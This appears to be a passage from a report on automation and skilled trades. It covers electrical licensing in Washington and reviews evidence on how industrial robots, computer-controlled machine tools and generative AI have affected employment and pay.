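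A contractor can sometimes use an unusual method without waiting for a new code. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *WSR 25-23-069* (2025) allows permit holders to apply for a variance, an exception for one installation, if they can show that their method is equally safe. A robotics company could apply for one if its wiring method departed from the code. If the finished wiring already met the code, the company might not need a variance, because the code is mainly about the installation. The certificate would be a harder legal problem, because only a person can hold one.

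Inspection has changed faster than licensing. EC&M's *Washington State Now Offers Virtual Electrical Inspections for ECs* (2020) reported that contractors could show their work to an inspector over a video call. At first, inspectors could use video only for checks of up to 15 minutes, and not for final approvals. Virtual inspections made up 16% of the total in the year to June 2025 and 22% a year later. The inspector still makes the decision but no longer has to drive to every site. Licensed trades could change in a similar way, with one electrician checking work at several sites by video, although Washington's current supervision rules would prevent this for trainees.

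### Safety and protection from competition

Washington's inspection figures give the safety argument some support. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Electrical Currents* (2025), inspectors wrote 62,775 corrections in the year to June 2025, or one for every five inspections, and 53% of them were for serious safety concerns. Contractors bought more than nine in ten permits, so licensed firms presumably did much of the faulty work. The figures are a good argument for inspection but a weaker one for licensing, because they don't show how many more mistakes unlicensed people would have made.

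Some of the exemptions also make sense as consumer protection. An owner may wire a home they plan to keep, but loses the exemption if they put it up for sale within 12 months of buying it. An owner who stays bears the consequences of their own wiring, but selling the renovated house would pass them to a buyer who can't see the cables behind the plaster.

Other parts of the system look more like protection for people already in the trade. Of the 14 voting members on Washington's electrical board, three are electrical contractors, three are certified electricians and only one represents the public. The state can't change its electrical rules until the board has had a chance to comment. The cap on trainees limits how many people can qualify each year. It is also hard to argue that a factory repairer is competent to wire the employer's building but not a customer's. The best defence of that distinction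 is that an employer knows the repairer's work and bears much of the risk, while a customer usually has to trust a stranger.

Economic studies link licensing to higher prices. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raises wages and reduces employment. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset about 80% of the price increase, but workers and consumers were still worse off overall. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied an online platform for home services and found that stricter licensing went with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers. Satisfaction is a poor measure of electrical safety, though, because a customer may be satisfied with wiring that overheats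 years later.

Neither study measured whether licensing slows the adoption of new technology, and it could instead speed it up. Higher wages make a labour-saving tool more valuable to a contractor, but a trade with influence over the rules can resist tools that threaten its members. In electrical work, licensing will probably delay machines that replace electricians for longer than it delays tools that let one electrician finish more jobs.

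## Employment studies of industrial robots and computer-controlled machines

No licensing rules delay the use of machines that can do the work of machinists and machine operators. Factories have been installing such machines for more than 50 years, so economists can study what happened to these workers afterward. Computer-controlled machine tools, which spread from the 1970s, cut and shape metal by following a program instead of a machinist's hand movements. Industrial robots spread widely from the 1990s and mostly weld, paint, assemble, pack and move materials. Most studies use robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. The federation counts only machines that run without an operator and can be reprogrammed for several tasks, which excludes looms and cranes.

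### Predicting where the robots went

The federation counts robots by country and industry, but not by town. Researchers therefore predict how many robots each area gained from its mix of industries:

predicted robots per 1,000 workers = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots that industry added per 1,000 workers)

Suppose a tenth of the workers in one town make car parts, and a tenth of those in another make furniture. If carmakers nationwide added 30 robots per 1,000 workers and furniture makers added one, the predicted increase is 3 robots per 1,000 workers in the first town and 0.1 in the second. Both towns started with the same share of workers in factories, so if employment later falls further in the first, robots are a plausible cause.

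Economists call this prediction an area's "exposure to robots". It estimates how many machines arrived, so it differs from an occupational exposure score.

The comparison would be misleading if industries bought robots because they were already in trouble. To reduce this risk, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) bases its predictions for the United States on robot adoption in European countries that were further ahead. Problems specific to American carmakers would then not affect the predictions, although problems shared by carmakers everywhere still could.

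### Losses in American labour markets

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. The country added about one robot per 1,000 workers in that period. In a zone that gained one robot per 1,000 workers, the share of the population with a job fell by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and wages fell by 0.77%, both relative to a zone that gained none.

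The national loss was smaller because robots also made goods cheaper for people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs in total and 3.3 per robot. They are less sure of this estimate because it depends on a model of how regions trade with each other.

The losses were concentrated in blue-collar factory work, particularly among machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. Machinists' long training evidently did not protect them. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found no occupation that clearly gained jobs in the affected areas, and about three-quarters of the additional people out of work stopped looking for a job.

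Most of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing, including in retail, personal services and construction. Factory workers who earn less spend less in local shops and on building work, so an electrician in a car-making town could lose work after the factories install robots, even though the robots can't do electrical work.

The car industry is the main reason for caution. It had 38% of all robots, and its share of local jobs accounts for two-thirds of the differences in predicted robots between zones, so anything else that hurt American car towns could be mistaken for an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated the effects of car-industry robots and other robots separately and found them similar. They also found that the affected zones had not done worse than others between 1970 and 1990.

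Imports from China also hurt manufacturing in the same years, and local areas lost about 2.5 times as many jobs to them as to robots. Controlling for these imports barely changed the robot estimate, because the imports mostly affected different industries. The main analysis stops in 2007 to avoid the recession that followed. Extending it to 2014 makes the employment effect 40% smaller and the wage effect 40% larger, perhaps because some jobs came back at lower pay.

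### Results across 17 countries

In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and lowered output prices. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

This contradicts the American results less than it seems to. A comparison of industries can miss the retail and construction jobs that disappear when factory workers spend less, which made up most of the American loss. A total near zero can also result from large losses and gains that cancel out, as the German evidence shows.

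### Germany: fewer factory jobs, more service jobs

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the American research design to 402 German local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. They found no effect on total employment. Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs outside manufacturing.

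| Jobs per additional robot | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | About −2 | −1.7 |
| Other sectors | About −4 | +2.0 |
| Total | About −6 | +0.3 |

The American rows for manufacturing and other sectors are approximate because they divide the six lost jobs in the proportions that Acemoglu and Restrepo report for a closely related estimate. Dauth and colleagues describe the German factory losses as about half the size of the American ones, a wider gap than the table suggests. By either comparison, the countries differ most outside manufacturing.

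The German figures are also imprecise. Dauth and colleagues calculated the margin of error in two ways, and by the more cautious method, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is statistically significant at the 5% level. The finding that robots caused no large fall in total employment is therefore more certain than the estimate of how many jobs moved.

Most of the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security. Some may be old jobs under a new employer. If a car plant dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning firm, the statistics show fewer manufacturing jobs and more service jobs, even if the same people do the cleaning. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have encouraged this kind of outsourcing.

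### Who lost in Germany

German manufacturers adjusted to robots mostly by hiring fewer young people. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay at the same plant when their industry adopted robots, and about three-quarters of this increase came from people who changed occupations within the plant. Their new occupations tended to be better paid and less routine. Young people in the affected areas more often went to university and less often trained as apprentices.

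Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers for 20 years. Average earnings hardly changed, but machine operators in an industry that added many robots (about 26 per 1,000 workers) earned less over the period than operators in one that added few (between five and six). The total difference was 41% of one year's starting pay, or about 2% of a year's pay each year if spread evenly.

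This is a substantial loss for a household, but much smaller than the word "replaced" suggests. Outcomes also varied widely around the average. Workers who stayed at their plant and took on new tasks gained, while those who had to leave typically earned less and did not easily recover. An operator's prospects therefore depended heavily on whether the employer had other work to offer.

### Why the totals differ

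Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, so workers kept spending, and shops and builders lost fewer customers than in the American areas. This may explain much of the difference between the two countries outside manufacturing.

Exports probably also helped. The growth in German service jobs came from robots in car production, and Germany sells many of its cars abroad. A carmaker with a large export market can sell many more cars when its costs fall, and it then needs more suppliers.

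The role of unions is less certain. The estimated loss of manufacturing jobs was about three times as large in German regions with low union membership as in regions with high membership, and workers in the high-membership regions were more likely to stay at their plant. But both estimates of job losses are imprecise, and the regions may differ in other ways. Young people's factory jobs also fell less where unions were strong, so the German data don't show that unions protected current workers partly at the expense of young people who would otherwise have been hired.

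### Growing firms and shrinking industries

Studies of individual firms often seem to contradict the regional job losses. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) cites four in which firms that adopted robots or other industrial equipment increased their productivity, output and total employment. In one of these, which Dauth and colleagues also mention, Spanish firms created jobs after investing in robots. The exception is research on the Netherlands, where workers were displaced even at the firms that automated.

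A firm can grow after automating while its industry loses jobs. For example, suppose two metalworking firms each employ 100 people to make 100 parts a day. One buys robots and now needs 70 workers to make 100 parts a day. It cuts its price and sells 150 parts a day, partly by taking customers from its rival, which now sells 60. At these rates, the first firm needs 105 workers and its rival needs 60, so their combined employment falls from 200 to 165.

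| | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 100 | 105 |
| Rival without robots | 100 | 60 |
| Both firms | 200 | 165 |

A study of the first firm would find that automation created five jobs. If both firms are in the same town, a regional study would find that the town lost 35 jobs overall. Both results would be correct. Comparing the two firms would make robots look even better for employment, because the first firm's gain would be measured against its rival's losses.

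Firms with full order books have more reason to buy robots than firms that are short of work, so some of the growth after a purchase may have happened anyway.

For an operator choosing an employer, the riskier job may be at the shop that never automates and loses its customers. The German results fit this pattern, since workers in industries with many robots were more likely to stay at their own plant but less likely to find work at another manufacturer.

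### Machine tools and machinists

Computer-controlled machine tools are the closest historical precedent for automating a skilled factory trade. Before them, a machinist read an engineering drawing and made precise cuts by turning wheels and pulling levers. The new tools stored those movements in a program that a less-skilled worker could run.

Boustan and colleagues estimated how quickly computer-controlled machine tools spread through seven metalworking industries. They combined a 1958 survey of each industry's tools with data on how quickly each type of tool became computerised in exports from Japan, Germany and Italy. Lathes, for instance, became computerised earlier than grinding machines. By 1990, computer-controlled tools made up about 38% of the predicted tool stock in aircraft manufacturing and 25% in motor vehicles.

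The table shows the effects of a 10-percentage-point increase in the share, roughly the gap between those two industries. The figures come from the June 2024 revision, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Group in the industry | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | −6%, not statistically significant |
| Production workers | −11% |
| Workers with a high school education or less | −14% to −21% |
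| College graduates | +19% |
| Non-union workers | −15% |
| Union members | No clear change |

Labour productivity rose by about 9%, and the industries shifted from factory-floor workers to programmers, engineers and office staff. The fall in production jobs and the rise in productivity are the most robust results, because they hold in every check that Boustan and colleagues ran. The growth in graduate jobs disappears when they leave out precision mechanisms, the industry with the highest share of computer-controlled tools. With only seven industries, a single one can strongly affect the results.

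An earlier version of the study, *Automation After the Assembly Line* (2022), reported that total employment rose in the affected industries, but the revision finds a small fall that could be due to chance. The journal version, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (2025), again reports higher productivity and fewer production jobs. Anyone who cites this case as proof that automation creates jobs is probably relying on the older result.

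Boustan and colleagues also compared American commuting zones from 1970 to 2000. Where the new tools spread more, metalworking employed a smaller share of the population, but other kinds of manufacturing made up for nearly all the loss. Men also found more work in wholesale and retail trade, and total employment did not fall. The census figures count jobs in each area and don't follow individuals, so they can't show whether the machinists who lost work got the new jobs, or what those jobs paid them.

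The other manufacturers could absorb workers partly because computer control took decades longer to spread to wood and plastics, which are harder to machine automatically. If general-purpose robots spread to metal, wood and plastics manufacturing at about the same time, displaced machinists would have fewer jobs to move to.

### Whether the remaining job needed more skill

Boustan and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how computer-controlled machine tools changed the skill required of workers. In a 1991 study, shops that adopted the tools replaced machinists with less-skilled machine tenders, but in a 2007 study, firms with the tools demanded more skill from the operators they hired.

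A computer-controlled machine can make its operator's job easier or harder, depending on who writes the program. If an engineer in an office writes it, the operator may only load metal and watch for faults. The job can become harder than before if the operator also programs the machine and corrects it. Autor and Thompson use this distinction between losing difficult tasks and losing easy ones to explain pay.

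Some workers retrained. Among men in metalworking without a bachelor's degree, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of machines that were computer-controlled raised college enrolment by 2.5 percentage points. This is a large increase relative to the average rate of about 5%, but most of the men still did not enrol.

Union members kept their jobs more often, either because unionised firms adopted the tools more slowly or because unions negotiated protection. Boustan and colleagues think negotiated protection is the more likely explanation. When General Motors planned to introduce computer-controlled tools at a New Jersey plant in 1984, the union accepted them in exchange for job guarantees and payments to workers who chose to leave. In the early 1970s, 45% of metalworkers belonged to a union, compared with around 10% of workers in the industry by 2010. A machinist today is therefore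 much less likely to have such protection.

### The case for repairers

Industrial repairers might gain from automation, since more machines need more maintenance. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to specialist firms that install, program and maintain them.

The employment studies give only limited support to the idea that robots benefit workers who repair machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no clear job growth in any occupation to offset the losses in areas with more robots. In Germany, a combined group of processing and maintenance workers lost about half as much in earnings as machine operators did. Repairers may have done better than the group's average, since it includes many people who don't repair machines, but the result is a reason to doubt that robots clearly benefited them.

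College degrees and certificates related to computer-controlled machinery grew rapidly between 1970 and 1980, as the machines began to spread, and again between 2010 and 2020, as robots became more common. The courses include robotics technology and mechatronics, which combines mechanical and electrical work. They also include industrial engineering, so the growth doesn't show how many graduates became repairers. It suggests that people who want to maintain newer machines may need more formal study than earlier repairers did.

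### From programmed robots to general ones

The robots in these studies were mostly programmed for fixed factory jobs, such as welding the same joint on every car. Their effects took decades to build up, partly because factories keep machines for a long time. Computer-controlled models rose from 25% of the value of Japan's lathe exports in 1975 to 95% in 1985, but factories kept using their old lathes for years afterwards. Even if every new machine could run without an operator, the old ones would still need operators for a while.

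General-purpose robots that are cheaper to set up could spread faster, and the historical estimates might then be too low. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that the effect of each robot could change once robots are much more common, so multiplying six lost jobs per robot by a forecast of robot sales may not predict job losses accurately.

The evidence is most useful for assessing the risk to machine operators, because newer robots are likely to do more of the same kinds of work in the same factories. Operators' high exposure scores are consistent with their past loss of work, as is the historical test of the patent scores. Machinists also have reason for concern, since they lost work to both robots and computer-controlled machines despite their training.

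These studies provide almost no direct evidence about electricians and plumbers. Neither industrial robots nor computer-controlled machines could do their work, so the studies can't show how employment would respond to a machine that could. They do show that robots in local factories can affect the building trades indirectly. Construction jobs fell in American areas with more robots but hardly changed in German areas with more robots.

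## Employment studies of AI exposure since 2022

Unlike the robot studies, studies of AI since late 2022 include electricians, but mostly in the comparison group. Researchers examine how programmers or customer service staff have fared relative to workers whom language models hardly affect, many of them in the building trades. Anything that raises demand for electricians can therefore make AI's effect on office jobs look larger than it is.

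### The usual comparison

Most of these studies rank occupations by an exposure score and pick a starting date near the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They then compare how employment changed in the two parts of the ranking:

estimated gap = change in high-exposure jobs − change in low-exposure jobs

If employment falls by 3% in exposed jobs and rises by 2% in the others, the gap is −5 percentage points. AI explains the whole gap only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That is a strong assumption for occupations as different as programming and roofing, particularly in years when technology firms were cutting back after heavy pandemic hiring and interest rates were rising fast.

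The scores also measure what AI could do at work, which is only loosely related to who uses it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a national sample of US workers about their own use. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations, but far from all. In most occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do. A "high-exposure" group therefore includes many people who do not use the technology, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

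### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known results use data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into fifths by the GPT-4 exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, with δ set to 0.5.

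There is no sign of widespread job loss in the sample. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young workers' employment in the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would now be at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is 19% (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

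The shortfall in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations comes from employers hiring fewer newcomers. After 2022, fewer people left or lost their jobs in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and among the young, the rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth. German manufacturers adjusted to robots in much the same way, by reducing hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use records of how people use Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 10% more for each standard deviation increase in how often people delegated an occupation's tasks to Claude. Using Claude as a helper had no such link with falling employment. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because higher interest rates or the aftereffects of the pandemic wouldn't obviously reduce employment more in jobs that people delegate to Claude than in jobs where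 they only ask it for help.

Employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and on-the-job training. The index of tacit knowledge includes mechanical knowledge, so skilled trades probably score high on it. The result is consistent with the idea that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks and supports what they learn by doing, but a simpler explanation is that employers needed more repairers and builders for reasons unrelated to AI.

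### Education, the pandemic and a national survey

The 19% figure is less certain than it looks. Exposed jobs mostly employ graduates, while graduates make up at most 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and the 9-point gap is only weakly statistically significant.

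The better estimate depends on what controlling for education removes. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, employers had a reason unrelated to AI to hire fewer of them, and 9 is the better estimate. If AI is good at what universities teach, the control removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is closer. Education can't be the whole explanation, because the same divergence appears among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, and there it extends to workers aged up to 30. The comparison among these occupations is more relevant to people without a degree who are choosing between a trade and clerical work.

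Pandemic hiring complicates the choice of starting date. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs, relative to the least exposed, had risen about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the earlier rise. The remaining 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal can't explain.

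The payroll sample also has too many large firms and very few with under ten employees, so it probably leaves out many electrical and plumbing contractors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap among young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 points in the survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The results are close in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. A revision to the survey's population weights may account for part of the difference.

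The direction of the result looks sound for young office workers. The size of the effect nationally is much less certain, and the 19% is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* examines whether the timing of the weakening in exposed jobs fits the start of the rate increases better than ChatGPT's release. It uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025, broken down by state and broad occupation, to estimate a worker's risk of being on unemployment benefits.

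That risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations, such as computing, than in the least exposed ones, such as construction. From early 2022 the advantage shrank, and in some later quarters it vanished. But the risk in exposed jobs started to rise months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards. A model without interest rates gives a large effect of exposure after November 2022, but the effect is no longer significant once the model allows exposed jobs to respond differently to interest rates.

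Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, since their gap for young workers moves only from 17.9 to 17.8 points when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. In the earlier *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they accepted that interest rates affect overall employment but disputed that rates account for the extra decline in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

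Neither test is decisive. The control for interest sensitivity is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly through industries that produce goods, so it may poorly describe what happened to office jobs in 2022. A freeze on entry-level hiring could leave unemployment claims almost unchanged, because graduates who have never been hired often can't claim benefits and have no previous occupation to report. Interest rates probably explain much of the general weakness in office employment and less of the trouble facing new entrants.

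The building trades have little exposure to AI, but they are sensitive to interest rates because customers borrow to build. Higher rates should therefore have hurt employment more in the low-exposure comparison group than in the high-exposure group, making the measured effect of AI look smaller.

### Why an average near zero can hide losses

Employment can fall sharply among young workers while staying steady overall because the young make up less than a tenth of the sample in the payroll data. In an occupation with 1,000 workers, 100 of them aged 22 to 25, a 19% fall in employment among the young would remove 19 jobs. Growth of just over 2% among the other 900 workers would offset that loss.

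Humlum and Vestergaard combine surveys of Danish workers with administrative records. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* summarizes their second round, which found that nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, with no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users did earn different amounts, but the difference existed before ChatGPT. This is strong evidence against chatbots quickly raising or lowering the pay of people who have jobs, but weaker evidence about people who might have been hired and weren't. The distinction matters because Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment but a fall in young people's hiring into exposed jobs.

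The same could happen in the trades, where a cut in trainees would show up in apprenticeship starts years before it affected the total number of electricians.

### Surveys with different starting dates

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. Dominski and Lee asked two language models to estimate what percentage of each O\*NET task AI could do at five stages of development, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to agents that carry out whole tasks. For example, the estimated exposure of customer service representatives rises from about 50% with early chatbots to over 80% with models that can reason.

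They then compared the period from October 2022 to March 2023 with the same months two years later. Occupations whose exposure rose more had falling employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. The associations were strongest for men and for workers under 30 or over 50. Occupations that depend most on manual work, whether routine or varied, were less affected, and some gained jobs.

That last result covers machine operators as well as repairers, which is rare in this literature. But it concerns only software, so it doesn't show that operators' jobs are safe from robots. The survey is also too small to represent most single occupations, so Dominski and Lee restricted the analysis to those with enough respondents.

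*Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, finds a different pattern. It uses the same survey but compares January 2023–June 2026 with 2017–2019. In the fitted model, employment falls by about 2.6% in the least exposed occupations and grows by 9.3% in the most exposed.

The different starting dates probably explain much of the disagreement. A hypothetical occupation with 100 workers in 2018, 120 at the end of the pandemic hiring boom in late 2022, and 112 in 2025 would have grown by 12% since 2018 but shrunk by 7% since late 2022. Dominski and Lee start near the peak of the boom, while Pew starts before it. Only the later date matches the arrival of chatbots, but starting there also captures the correction that would have followed the boom anyway.

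*Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026) uses an AI exposure score that runs from 0 to 3.5 and covers 480 occupations. It gives some of the scores: 0.70 for construction labourers, 0.80 for carpenters and 3.10 for software developers. The table shows how employment changed for each extra point of exposure.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
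| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8%, not significant | +0.7%, not significant |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, explains that only a relatively small share of men without degrees work in highly exposed jobs, while many drive trucks, work in construction or move freight. Women with the same education more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service staff. Because the two columns compare quite different occupations, the first row is not evidence that these men should look for jobs with more AI exposure.

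The model's fitted line shows almost no change in employment since 2017–19 for men in a job with the carpenters' score, but carpenters' actual employment may have changed quite differently. Pew doesn't claim that AI caused any of these changes.

Like Pew, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found growth in exposed jobs. Occupations where Microsoft's Copilot is most applicable gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. The paper also found that occupations with a high or moderate probability of computerisation, as estimated by Frey and Osborne, did worse on employment than those with a low one, which is the direction Frey and Osborne predicted. This doesn't show that the probabilities are useful forecasts, because they added nothing useful to a simpler measure of routine work in the earlier test on data from 2013 to 2018.

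International evidence is limited. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) compares nine broad occupational groups across countries to test whether exposed groups grow more slowly where firms hire more AI specialists. The estimate is negative under all five measures of exposure. But a few countries dominate the data so heavily that the sample is equivalent to fewer than five independent cases, and a test that accounts for this gives about a one-in-six probability of seeing such a result by chance.

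The choice of exposure score can change the sign of the estimated relationship between exposure and employment, even when everything else stays fixed. Yin and Ogut compared exposure with official projections of job growth. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with 1.5 points less projected growth when they used Copilot records and 1.7 points more when they used ChatGPT records. Changing the language model that rates the tasks had a similar effect in the county estimates described earlier.

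### Unemployment records from 2010 to 2020

Although individual scores are unstable, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, offer the best evidence that they contain information about job loss. They collected monthly records from every state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020 and calculated the risk of unemployment for each occupation, state and month. Earlier tests had mostly relied on employment totals, which can't distinguish a worker who was laid off from one who retired and was not replaced.

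Individually, the exposure scores were poor predictors of an occupation's unemployment risk and of statewide unemployment and job separations. Combined in one model, they accounted for an additional 18% of the variation in unemployment risk beyond a baseline that included education, the skills each occupation needs, the season and the region.

The baseline controls for the season, which makes this a demanding test for manual work. Roofers and bricklayers claim benefits every winter, so without that control any score that picks out outdoor jobs would seem to predict unemployment. The scores still added information after the adjustment, plausibly because one measures exposure to robots, another to software and a third to language, and a job can be at risk from any of them. A machinist's low score on a language measure gives no information about machine tools, but a model that also includes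 a robot or patent score can use both.

Prediction alone does not show that automation shapes US unemployment, though Frank and colleagues take the result as a sign that it does. A set of scores can also reflect other causes of job insecurity, such as competition from imports, and a combination of several scores will usually fit past data better than one. The records also end in 2020, before people outside a few laboratories had used modern chatbots. The results do support consulting several scores built in different ways when assessing the risk to an occupation, and distrusting headlines based on only one.

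### Official projections for the trades

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, projects that total US employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035. The table lists the projections for seven broad groups alongside exposure scores from Sartor and colleagues' October study. The scores are in standard deviations from the average occupation.

| Occupational group | Robot exposure | Language-model exposure | Projected change in jobs |
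|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 | +5.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 | +4.3% |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 | −0.4% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 | +5.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 | −4.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 | +7.3% |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 | +2.9% |

Neither score ranks the groups in order of projected growth. Production and repair have almost the same scores on both measures, but their projected growth differs by nearly six percentage points. Production includes machinists and most factory machine operators, while industrial repairers are in the repair group, which is projected to grow. The production average also combines very different jobs. In the previous round of projections, employment of milling-machine setters was expected to fall 14.4% by 2034.

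Electricians do better than any of the manual groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports median pay of $63,190 in May 2025 and expects employment to grow by 9%, or 75,900 jobs. It also expects about 72,700 openings a year. Growth accounts for only about 7,600 of these, and the rest come from replacing electricians who retire or change occupation. An apprentice's chances therefore depend much more on whether contractors keep replacing those who leave than on whether the trade expands.

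The outlook for electricians has not improved since the last round of projections. O\*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends* gives the earlier national figures of 818,700 electricians in 2024, growth of 77,400 jobs by 2034 and 81,000 openings a year. The new figure for annual openings is about a tenth lower.

The AI exposure categories that BLS published alongside these projections are a separate product, and BLS regards the effect of AI on employment as "highly uncertain". Electricians' low exposure is therefore not necessarily the reason for their projected 9% growth.

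### Data centres

The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes AI in its projections as a source of demand. It expects electricity use to rise, largely because of AI and the data centres that run it, and expects this to drive growth in four of the ten fastest-growing industries. Utilities is projected to be the fastest-growing sector, at 9.8%. Data processing and related services, the industry that operates data centres, is projected to grow by 25.1%.

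The job gains are smaller than these percentages suggest. Utilities add 58,800 jobs over the decade and data processing adds 120,400, but many of those will go to people who aren't electricians. Construction as a whole adds 410,700. None of these figures separately counts the electricians who build data centres, because they normally work for contractors and are included under construction.

The building phase probably matters most to electricians, who have to install and test a data centre's power distribution, backup generators and cooling before it opens. The maintenance crew it needs afterwards is presumably much smaller. Demand for electricians therefore depends on how many new sites companies start each year, and it can fall even while the number of finished data centres keeps rising.

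### When the trades are the comparison group

Studies of office jobs count electricians as unaffected by AI, but AI companies pay for data centres that employ electricians. Part of the measured gap could therefore come from AI creating jobs in the trades rather than removing them from offices.

A rough calculation limits how much the data centre boom could have affected the payroll result. Suppose the building trades make up a tenth of young workers in the three less exposed fifths, and data centres have raised the trades' employment by 20 percentage points. Both figures are invented, and the second is deliberately high. Without the boom, the comparison group would have grown by 8% instead of 10%, and the shortfall for exposed workers would be 17.6% instead of 19%. Even if the comparison group had not grown at all, the shortfall would still be 11%.

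Brynjolfsson and colleagues test their result by leaving out computer occupations and technology firms. Their main text has no matching test that leaves out the building trades, though it would be easy to run. Three of their other results help to fill the gap:

- **The middle of the ranking.** Most building trades should be in the least exposed fifth. If a boom had inflated that fifth, young workers there would have pulled ahead of those in the next two. They didn't. The second fifth grew 3.9 points more and the third 1.3 points less, and neither difference is significant. The break comes between the third fifth and the fourth.
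- **Jobs that are less sensitive to interest rates.** The decline also appears when the comparison uses only occupations in the lower half for interest-rate exposure. Construction is highly exposed to interest rates, so this half probably contains few building trades.
- **Older workers.** A building boom should raise demand for experienced electricians too, and so open a gap among older workers. No such gap exists.

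The third check fails if contractors met the extra demand mainly by taking on apprentices, but the checks together make it unlikely that data centres account for much of the shortfall.

Care work may distort the comparison more than construction does. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly updates of the payroll figures place home health aides in the two least exposed fifths and show that the youngest aides now have the fastest job growth. An ageing population needs more aides regardless of AI. Healthcare support is also the fastest-growing group in the official projections, at 13.3%.

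*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares each of 72 industries only with others in the same broad sector, so that a software publisher is not compared with a builder. Without this restriction, exposed industries appear to have weaker employment at existing workplaces. The paper attributes this to retail, wholesale and information lagging behind health care and construction, rather than to AI.

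Another method subtracts the experience of older workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calculates a "triple difference":

(young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

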